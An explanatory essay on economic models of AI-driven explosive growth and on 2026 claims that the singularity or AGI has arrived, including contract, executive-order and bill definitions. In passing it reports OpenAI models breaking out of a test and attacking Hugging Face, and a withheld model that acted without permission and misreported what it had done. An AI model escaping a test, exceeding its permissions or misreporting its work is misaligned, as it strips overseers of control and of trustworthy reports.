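However much the machines improve, output can rise at most 20-fold if workers stay where they are and at most 400-fold if they all move.

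| Share of tasks that become free | Most that output can rise if workers stay | Most that output can rise if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 95% | 20-fold | 400-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

Machines that could do just over half of all work would therefore multiply output by two to four. An economy growing at 2% a year quadruples in 70 years without them. The higher figures also assume that displaced workers can do the remaining jobs, which is optimistic when those jobs require very different skills, such as when a translator has to become a roofer.

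Growth could be very fast for a time even if the total gain is limited. If output rose 400-fold in 20 years, it would grow by 35% a year, enough to count as explosive by Davidson's definition. The same gain spread over 300 years would mean average growth of only 2% a year, which nobody would call a singularity.

The result also depends heavily on the elasticity. The next table keeps the automated share at 95%.

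| Elasticity between tasks | Most that output can rise if workers stay | Most that output can rise if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tasks needed in fixed proportions) | No gain | 20-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |
| 0.67 | 400-fold | 8,000-fold |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

Two economists could therefore agree that machines will do 95% of tasks and still disagree about whether the gain will be 20-fold or unlimited.

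The model also helps explain why two centuries of automation have not made growth explode. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the *remaining* tasks every year produces steady growth of about 2%, provided machines are plentiful. Growth can therefore stay steady as automation continues, as long as there is always human work left to automate.

### What changes at 100%

When no task needs a person, machines and workers become perfect substitutes, and the limit on output disappears. In Nordhaus's example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none, as in a drone, makes output per pilot infinite.

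Total output would not become infinite as well, because real machines are never free. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of these chips has been doubling every ten months. At that pace, matching all eight billion people would take another eight years. AI could therefore become capable of every mental task years before there were enough chips to do all the mental work.

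Expensive machines could cause a longer delay, but Trammell and Korinek show that it need not last forever. As wages rise, machines that were too expensive become worth building, even if they never get cheaper. For example, if a care robot costs 640 and a carer costs 40, the two would cost the same after 140 years if the robot's price stayed fixed and the carer's wage rose by 2% a year.

Machines might also reach 100% and then fall back, because new technology creates new jobs, such as web development. Trammell and Korinek reply that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities. Once machines have all of these, they can do any new job that a person could.

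This reply assumes that machines can learn new jobs on their own. If people had to teach them every new task, teaching would be work that machines could not do, and the automated share would remain below 100%. Machines could reach the work milestone with human teachers, but if their teaching were hard to replace, the number of teachers would eventually limit growth. There is therefore a stronger reason to require self-directed learning for unlimited growth than for the milestone.

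### Explosions without full automation

Aghion, Jones and Jones also found that growth can explode while people still do some of the work. This requires an elasticity of about 1, and machines must help with research as well as production. Trammell and Korinek express the result in two equations:

Y ∝ A × K^α

g ∝ A^(−β) × K^ξ

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, g is the growth rate of technology and K is the number of machines. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponents α (alpha) and ξ (xi) measure how much machines contribute to production and to research, respectively, and β is again the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The population is constant.

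1. If people invest a steady share of output, the number of machines grows in line with output, so K ∝ A × K^α. Solving for K gives K ∝ A^(1/(1−α)).
2. Substituting this into the second equation gives g ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β).
3. If that exponent is above zero, the equation reaches infinity at a definite date, as the growth equation for AI research does when b is above zero.

Growth therefore explodes if ξ/(1−α) is greater than β. The feedback is strong because better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, which do more research.

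With an elasticity of 1 and equally important tasks, α is the share of production tasks that machines do. If they do the same share of research tasks, the share needed for an explosion is 1/(1 + r), where r is now the returns to research effort for the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that r is about one-third, which puts the required share at 75%. Another estimate, which allows for a fall in researchers' average ability as their numbers grew, is three-fifths, which would lower the required share to 63%.

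In this version, automating "most" work could be enough to make growth explode. People could keep a quarter of all tasks forever without stopping the explosion, but with an elasticity of 0.5, keeping 5% could stop it.

Full automation can also stop at production or at research, and the results differ.

| What machines take over completely | What happens to growth |
|---|---|
| Production, with technology fixed | Fast and steady |
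| Production, with technology improving steadily | Speeds up forever, but output is never infinite |
| Research only | Explodes if r is above 1, otherwise rises much less |
| Production and research | Output reaches infinity at a definite date in the equations |

If r is one-third, automating research alone raises the long-run growth rate by only 50%, and even that growth requires a growing population. Trammell and Korinek still expect a temporary burst, which might last long enough for the automated researchers to invent machines that can do everything else. They also cite much higher returns for particular technologies, including about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for software.

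Other obstacles could also prevent explosive growth. Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that progress may depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can divide their work and combine the results. Businesses may also lose interest in research if each invention becomes obsolete before it has paid for itself. In a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, partly automating research slows growth for this reason.

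### Restrepo's economy

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) describes an economy in which machines do all essential work but growth still doesn't explode. He distinguishes between bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy and delivering goods are probably bottlenecks. People value hospitality and live performance, but these may be supplementary because the economy could keep growing with a fixed amount of each.

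By this reasoning, *which* tasks machines can't do matters more than how many. The last 5% will hold growth back if it consists of repairing power lines, but may not do so at all if it consists of concerts and hotel receptions.

Restrepo assumes that AI can do any work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He proves that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. For example, a machine might cook ten meals an hour and a person only four, but if machines have an even larger advantage in writing reports, it makes sense at first for them to write reports and leave the cooking to people. As machines multiply, they can write ever more reports, but a person still cooks only four meals an hour. If the economy needs both reports and meals, some machines eventually have to cook.

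From then on, an hour of the cook's time saves 24 minutes of machine time, so the cook earns the price of those 24 minutes for each hour worked. In Restrepo's basic model, that price settles at a constant level, so the cook's wage stops rising while output continues to grow. Labour's share of income therefore shrinks towards zero. Total wages still end up at least as high as before AI, provided land and other resources are not scarce.

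The economy's output then has a simple form:

Y = P × (Q + H)

Q is computing power, H is the computing power that human workers save, and P is how much output each unit produces. (Restrepo's full equation adds a bounded amount for supplementary work that only people do.) Before full automation, computing power and human skill multiply each other, so a shortage of either limits output. Once automation is complete, they add instead, and because H is fixed while Q keeps growing, output eventually grows at the same rate as Q.

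Automating science raises this rate to a new constant level. Output then grows at (1 + 1/β) times the growth rate of computing power. If computing power grows by 20% a year and β is 3, output grows by about 27% a year indefinitely.

Restrepo gets steady growth because he assumes that computing power expands at a fixed rate, however rich the economy becomes. In Trammell and Korinek's equations, a richer economy buys more machines, and growth explodes under the same full automation. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), which uses a model where savings pay for new capital, also finds that growth explodes at a definite date.

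The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast factories can be built. Restrepo's assumption is reasonable for a few years, since building a chip factory takes time however much money is available. It is harder to defend over several decades, because companies already buy more chips when they have more money. *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests estimating the limit by using government supply-chain data to calculate how fast physical capital could reproduce itself without human labour.

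Restrepo's economy would satisfy Growiec and Prettner's definition of the singularity, because it could carry on if everyone stopped working. It would meet Nordhaus's 20% standard only if computing power grew fast enough, and it would never produce a finite-time singularity.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in US economic data. He started with a simulation in which the number of workers is constant, machines improve by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 1.25. Growth accelerates slowly at first and becomes extreme after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year when capital, meaning machines and other assets, earns about 80% of all income. He then listed the features an economy on this path should have and checked the data for them.

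| Expected sign | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and workers are substitutes | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Peaked in the 1950s, and only 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital earns a rising share of income | Up about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Ratio falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
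| Computers, software and similar assets make up more of all capital | Share rising, especially for intellectual property | Positive |
| Official statistics miss a surge in productivity | No broad rise in productivity outside the IT industries up to 2014 | Negative |

Both positive results suggest that a singularity is distant. At the pace since 2000, capital's share of income would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level. Nordhaus also examined 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929 and found that people tend to spend a slightly smaller share of their money on goods whose prices fall fastest. That slows overall growth a little, because the fastest-improving industries shrink as a share of the economy. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

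### What the newer data show

Nordhaus's data end around 2015, before modern language models. Trammell and Korinek report that extending his analysis to 2025 does not change the conclusions. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 indicators, three of them based on Nordhaus's tests. On 1 July 2026, it rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence, and found "no decisive evidence" overall.

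The six neutral indicators include growth in output, in output per hour and in overall productivity, the three that an explosion would have to change. The four mild ones are interest rates, electricity generation and two measures of investment in information technology. Interest rates, which were neutral in an earlier version of the tracker, matter because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders can charge higher rates.

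The two "strong" ratings, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets, are weaker evidence than they sound. Both shares have been rising for years, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab compares each indicator with what would have been likely if its trend had stopped in 2010. An indicator can therefore be rated strong because an old trend continued, even if AI had no new effect.

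The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also dropped Nordhaus's test of capital relative to output, because the ratio could rise or fall as a singularity approached. Companies might build huge numbers of machines before they raise output much, which would push the ratio up. Later, each machine would produce more and more, which would push it down. The fall that Nordhaus counted against a singularity is therefore not clear evidence either way.

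The tests could also miss an explosion that starts in AI research. Trammell and Korinek point out that this theory predicts very little warning in economic data, since AI could improve enormously inside a few companies before it changed production elsewhere. Flat productivity figures are good evidence against Nordhaus's gradual path, but much weaker evidence against a sudden one.

### Would GDP record an explosion?

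Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that official US statistics understate annual growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the country. It warned that the gap could widen to 2 points by 2028. Adding even 2 points would leave growth far below 20%.

In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil argued that the economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) found that US growth exceeded that rate in only two years between 2002 and 2024, one during a housing boom and the other during the recovery from the pandemic. In a later book, Kurzweil gave a more radical explanation for the missing growth, arguing that GDP ignores most of the value of free digital services. GDP counts a smartphone as a few hundred dollars, although it is far more powerful than a computer that cost $3.1 million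 in 1963.

This makes his claim harder to test, since almost any growth figure would be compatible with large hidden gains. But GDP can indeed miss real gains. Trammell argues that self-replicating robots could make either prosperity or GDP explode without the other. GDP growth weights each product by its share of spending, so a product that becomes abundant and nearly free may soon contribute very little to measured growth.

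For anyone who defines the singularity by GDP, the Foundation for American Innovation calculated how fast growth would have to be to count as a break from the recent trend. It fitted a standard statistical model to US growth since late 2020 and worked out the range in which 99% of future quarters should fall. A quarter of growth at an annual rate of 5% would be within that range, so it wouldn't be evidence of a break. A single quarter at 10% would be well outside it, though a rapid recovery from a war or a pandemic could also produce that figure.

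## Who says it has arrived, and who decides?

Four well-known people in the AI industry said in 2026 that the singularity or AGI had begun. They used different terms, gave no precise definition, and left journalists to explain what they meant. Most of these claims led only to arguments. But definitions of AGI and superintelligence have appeared in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, an order from the US president, and a bill that would impose prison sentences.

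### Hassabis and Altman

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, said that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quoted him in August, when he was handing over day-to-day control of the laboratory to concentrate on the future of AGI. His phrase implies that the singularity has begun but is far from complete, so it best fits a definition of the singularity as a process. He could be right even if no machine yet matches people in every area. But nothing could show that he was wrong unless he also said what would count as completing the process.

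Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in a podcast released on 25 July. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said. "This is the moment." A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

Three news organisations defined the singularity differently when reporting Sam Altman's claim that it had arrived. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described it as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans in Fortune's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Zahn (2026) described it as technology becoming able to improve itself in ABC News's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*. Axios called it the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution.

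| Explanation | Kind of definition | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses humans (Quiroz-Gutierrez) | Capability threshold | AI often beats professionals at office documents but fails most freelance projects |
| AI can improve itself (Zahn) | Capability that could start a process | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research, and people still direct the whole |
| Machines begin to accelerate their own evolution (Axios) | Process | AI speeds up some research, but probably not enough for progress to accelerate by itself |

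The Axios wording is the easiest to satisfy because it only requires that machines "begin" to accelerate their own evolution. A coding assistant that saves an engineer an hour a day on the next model arguably meets that standard, and machines may have met it years before Altman spoke. Axios added that the industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement, since people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computers.

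The choice of explanation also determines which objections matter. For example, the argument that a model's weights stay fixed while people use it is an objection to the claim that AI can improve itself, but it is irrelevant to whether AI surpasses humans, because a machine could do that without learning anything new.

Altman had given a fuller account in "The Gentle Singularity", a June 2025 blog post in which he argued that the transformation would be gradual and each improvement would soon become routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out that on this view people stay in control and daily life still seems normal, so any new capability can count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. That makes the claim very hard to refute. Gradual change also fits poorly with "this is the moment", since there is no reason to pick July 2026 over the previous January, when Elon Musk had already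 begun saying much the same thing.

Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Fortune that the singularity had not arrived and gave two conditions for it. People would have to lose control of an AI, and the AI would have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face partly met the first condition, although OpenAI could still shut them down. They did not meet the second, because they were trying to complete a task people had given them.

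Jackson's conditions are about independence, while most definitions of the singularity are about ability or progress. A system could meet both of his conditions without being very intelligent. A computer worm that spreads from machine to machine almost meets them. The intelligence explosion that Good predicted, on the other hand, could happen in a laboratory whose staff never lost control. So Jackson and Altman disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "singularity" means.

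### Brockman's "AGI era"

On 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) linked his remark to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter.

By that definition, the evidence is against him, since Astra failed about four-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. That test covers only part of the economy, but a system that outperformed people at most valuable work would presumably do better on it.

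Brockman's full remarks were more cautious than the headline. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from The New Stack in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. Siegler, a technology columnist, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

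Infobae offered a more charitable reading by separating three uses of "AGI". Functional AGI does well-defined tasks under human supervision. Robust AGI can work alone, remembers, and learns from experience. Some people also use the term for superintelligence, a system that surpasses everyone. According to Infobae, Brockman probably meant functional AGI, and he had good evidence for it.

The phrase "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's Charter does not distinguish between a model that acts without instructions and one that an employer could safely leave alone. On 28 September, the company held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that in tests the model sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. Such a model is autonomous in the first sense, but an employer could not safely leave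 it alone.

Aidan Clark, an OpenAI researcher, also said at the briefing that Astra was the company's first model for which earlier models had played a major role in supervising the training. This may matter more for the singularity than the label did. Siegler thought that if this kind of work accelerated, it would be far more important than a declaration of AGI. However, supervising a training run is only part of building a model, and people could still have decided what Astra should learn and which methods to use.

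### Has anyone proved the Riemann hypothesis?

Musk, who runs the AI developer SpaceXAI, made the boldest claim when he posted on 22 November that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed readers to the singularity. According to El Cronista (2026), he was replying to the commentator Liv Boeree, who had joked that a 19th-century question about the zeros of a function now affected the valuation of a trillion-dollar AI company.

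That question was the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann studied what is now called the zeta function, which is closely related to how the prime numbers are spread out. It equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other points lie on the line where the real part is 1/2.

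On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Reports then disagreed about whether the problem was still open. Outlook India described it as unsolved and cited an Anthropic experiment in which Claude had improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic acknowledged in its own account that this separate work "couldn't resolve the Riemann hypothesis itself", so it is not evidence against the later claim.

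Alpöge published a four-page statement and the proof as code, but no ordinary human-readable version of the proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* described how he divided the work with Claude. He started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis. The method depends on a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced that tool with a series of transformations, and that Claude calculated how many the argument required. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and that his summary of Claude's part of the argument "might make zero sense".

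Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, gives readers a reason to trust this argument even though its author does not fully understand it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel tests each step against basic rules of logic. Claude produces likely answers, whereas the kernel rejects any step with a gap in it.

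The code runs to about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, and checkers had to establish three things about it:

1. **Each step follows from earlier ones.** Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that every file passed Lean's kernel. Two other checkers, including one written separately in the language Rust, also accepted the proof, so a bug in one program is unlikely to explain the result.
2. **The proof makes no hidden assumptions.** Sutherland found that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.
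3. **The theorem is really the Riemann hypothesis.** Lean can show that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that this statement is the famous problem. Two comparison tools confirmed that it matches the version already in Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics for Lean.

The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 21 November, according to *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), from the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, and IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not every generalisation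 that mathematicians have proposed.

The claim is therefore very probably true, although the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not accepted it. Its website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing reflected its procedure, not a mistake in the proof. HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* later reported that the institute had moved the hypothesis to a list of "active" problems, but this source is weak because it is an automated summary and names the wrong mathematician.

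Mathematicians also want to understand why the hypothesis is true. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* that a proof that passes the computer's check will very probably satisfy him too, but he still has to do the work. According to IBTimes Australia, the Fields Medal winner James Maynard was delighted by the news but found an AI-produced proof "slightly unsatisfying". He pointed out that nobody fully understands the argument yet.

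### Does one proof show superintelligence?

The proof is strong evidence that AI has advanced faster than most experts expected. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 forecast that solving long-standing problems in mathematics would take 27 years. In October 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that people and AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

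It is much weaker evidence for Musk's conclusion, because superintelligence usually means outperforming humans in nearly every field. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, defines it more strictly as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way", as quoted by Outlook India. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without meeting either definition. Mathematics is far broader than chess, but it is still one field, and it is unusual because a computer can check the answers exactly.

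Vinge's definition gives Musk more support, because it allows a person and a computer to be superhumanly intelligent together. In about six weeks, Alpöge and Claude solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years, and neither had done it alone. That might count as superhuman intelligence in mathematics, but Vinge's singularity also requires the runaway change that he expected to follow.

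Musk did not say which model he meant or which definition he was using. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied the same day that there is still no level-5 self-driving car, meaning one that can drive without human help in all conditions. He said most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, whereas companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that robots can't come close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

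NDTV (2026) collected three answers from other users.

One objection to LeCun's comparison is that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. This is fair, and Chollet's measure of intelligence also takes earlier experience into account. But 17 years at 16 waking hours a day is only about 100,000 hours, and the learner spent nearly all of them doing things other than driving. A company with one billion hours of driving data has 10,000 times as many hours. The comparison therefore needs correcting, but a large difference remains.

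Another user replied that superhuman self-driving cars already carry paying passengers, and that level 5 is irrelevant. LeCun did set a harder test for the machine than for the teenager, because nobody with 20 hours of practice can drive safely in all conditions. If the existing cars have fewer accidents than people on the same roads, they drive better there. But the reply does little to support Musk, because narrow AI could also drive better than people on some roads.

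The third user said LeCun sounded like people in 2024 who mocked ChatGPT for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". Engineers often fix such weaknesses, which is a good reason to expect better robots. But Musk's claim was about the present, and later fixes wouldn't show that the robots are better already.

LeCun has the stronger argument if superintelligence means superiority in nearly every field, because he only has to show that people are far ahead in a few important ones. If Musk meant only mental work, the driving and robot examples would be much weaker evidence, and LeCun would need others. LeCun also didn't say what result would persuade him, and a critic who can always name another task that machines can't do is as hard to refute as an executive who calls every new capability a sign of the singularity.

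### AGI as a contract term

For several years, Microsoft could have lost valuable rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI had declared that it had built AGI. The companies' early agreements excluded AGI from those rights and left OpenAI's board to decide when the company had built it. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit.

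A profit test is easier to check than the Charter's definition, but it measures earnings rather than capability. If OpenAI built a system that could do every job and then gave it away, the system might never qualify. A narrow program for placing advertisements could qualify if it earned enough. Halving the price of a product could also delay when it counts as AGI by years, without changing the product. Suleyman's proposal to test AI by whether it can make $1 million has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

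OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement in October 2025. OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had reached AGI, because an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's models would last until 2032 and include models built after AGI.

Even if a panel decides, its members need to agree on a definition. One expert might use the Charter's wording, another the ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues, and a third the ability to learn new skills as efficiently as a person. They could agree on every test result for a model and still vote differently.

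The companies have since changed the agreement again. At the September briefing, a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. He replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". His reference to an "AGI era" therefore did not trigger a panel vote or change any payments to Microsoft.

### The president's order

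On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the order in full. It applies to letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes, and agencies don't have to change old ones.

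Trump gave his reason the same day. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes him as saying, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial," and "It's very powerful." Ten days earlier, he had asked his followers to choose between Superior, Extreme and Supreme Intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*, but he used none of those names.

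The order changed the name, but for now "Super Intelligence" covers exactly what federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Infobae summarises the legal definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have defined. A program that recommends films would qualify, although it is nowhere near superintelligence in Bostrom's or Vinge's sense. Under this definition, people set the objectives, whereas Jackson thinks the singularity requires AI that sets its own.

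The order has little legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter advised companies in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that it changes no statute, places no duties on private parties and contains no penalties. But it gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that reflects the powers described in the order's opening section. Those include amplifying human ingenuity and helping people achieve what was "previously impossible".

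That description would be hard to turn into a legal test, because a telescope also lets people do things that were previously impossible. The drafters would have to choose a task, a level of performance and a way to measure it. Only Congress can change the statute. Arnold & Porter pointed out that a broader or narrower definition could change which products fall under laws that use the old one. For example, if Congress limited the definition to systems that outperform experts, those laws might no longer cover a simple program that screens job applicants, even if it treated applicants unfairly.

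The order doesn't say whether the adviser must publish the proposal, so the deadline could pass without the public seeing a definition. The new name spread faster:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" |
| 4 October | Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence |
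| 8 October | Trump wrote that the White House considers people who use the old term "THE ENEMY" |
| 16 November | The Food and Drug Administration adopted the new term and said that companies had no new obligations |
| 28 November | Trump said the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would make the term mandatory |

Carter (2026) reported the 4 October announcement in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The SEC, which regulates companies listed on the stock market, had announced no formal change by 29 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a binding rule would probably need a formal process, including an estimate of its costs and benefits. Companies could also challenge it in court as compelled speech.

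### A bill to ban superintelligence

In the week before the order, members of Congress had introduced a bill to ban something with nearly the same name. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines artificial superintelligence as AI that either "surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields" or is able to wipe out humanity or strip it of power. Under the bill, which has not become law, anyone who recklessly breaks certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

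The first part of this definition is a capability threshold with the same problem as "most economically valuable work". Whether a system meets it depends on which fields count and how many make "most". The second part is about danger. A program that could only design a deadly virus might meet it, so a system could legally be a superintelligence without general intelligence.

A separate part of the bill would pause the development of "advanced" AI, which it generally defines as a system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can calculate that number before training starts, so they can know in advance whether the rule applies. But a developer could avoid the pause by stopping at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, even if better methods made that model more capable than an older one above the threshold. To address this, the bill would let a new government department adjust the threshold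 every year.

Congress may also have to define recursive self-improvement, which *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes as AI systems helping to build new models with little human involvement. The roundup cites a report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits of this process. Her party will control both houses from January, so a version of the requirement could become law.

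### Who benefits from vagueness?

Because the definitions are vague, Altman can say that the singularity is here, and Brockman that the AGI era has begun, without naming a result that would prove them wrong. Sceptics can be just as vague when they deny that anything has arrived. This hurts people who have to act on such claims, such as an employer deciding whether to train new staff or an investor deciding what a company is worth.

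A vague contract term favours whoever has the power to interpret it. Under the early agreement, OpenAI's board had that power, and Microsoft would have had to accept its judgement. A precise test or an independent panel protects the other party. Microsoft gained that protection in 2025, but OpenAI also benefited, because a panel's verdict would have been harder to dispute than its own.

Vague wording in a law that can punish people gives power to officials and courts. A developer who could face 20 years in prison needs to know in advance whether a system "surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields", and there is no agreed test for that. A developer can check in advance whether a system exceeds a limit on computing operations, but such a limit leaves the public less protected if smaller models become dangerous.

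The president's order is unusual because the legal definition is settled for now and only the word is misleading. Companies and agencies can carry on as before, but readers of official documents are worse off. A government report that 22% of businesses use "Super Intelligence" would be describing the same chatbots and other software as a report about AI. Superintelligence in the older sense would also be harder to find in those documents.

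A precise definition doesn't help outsiders much if only the company has the evidence. Under the rewritten FRONTIER Act, "little human involvement" could mean AL5 on Anthropic's scale, where AI works without people, or AL4, where a person supervises. Even if Congress chose one, somebody would have to grade the work. Anthropic currently does this with its own models and records, so the required audits would be useful only if the auditors could examine those records themselves.
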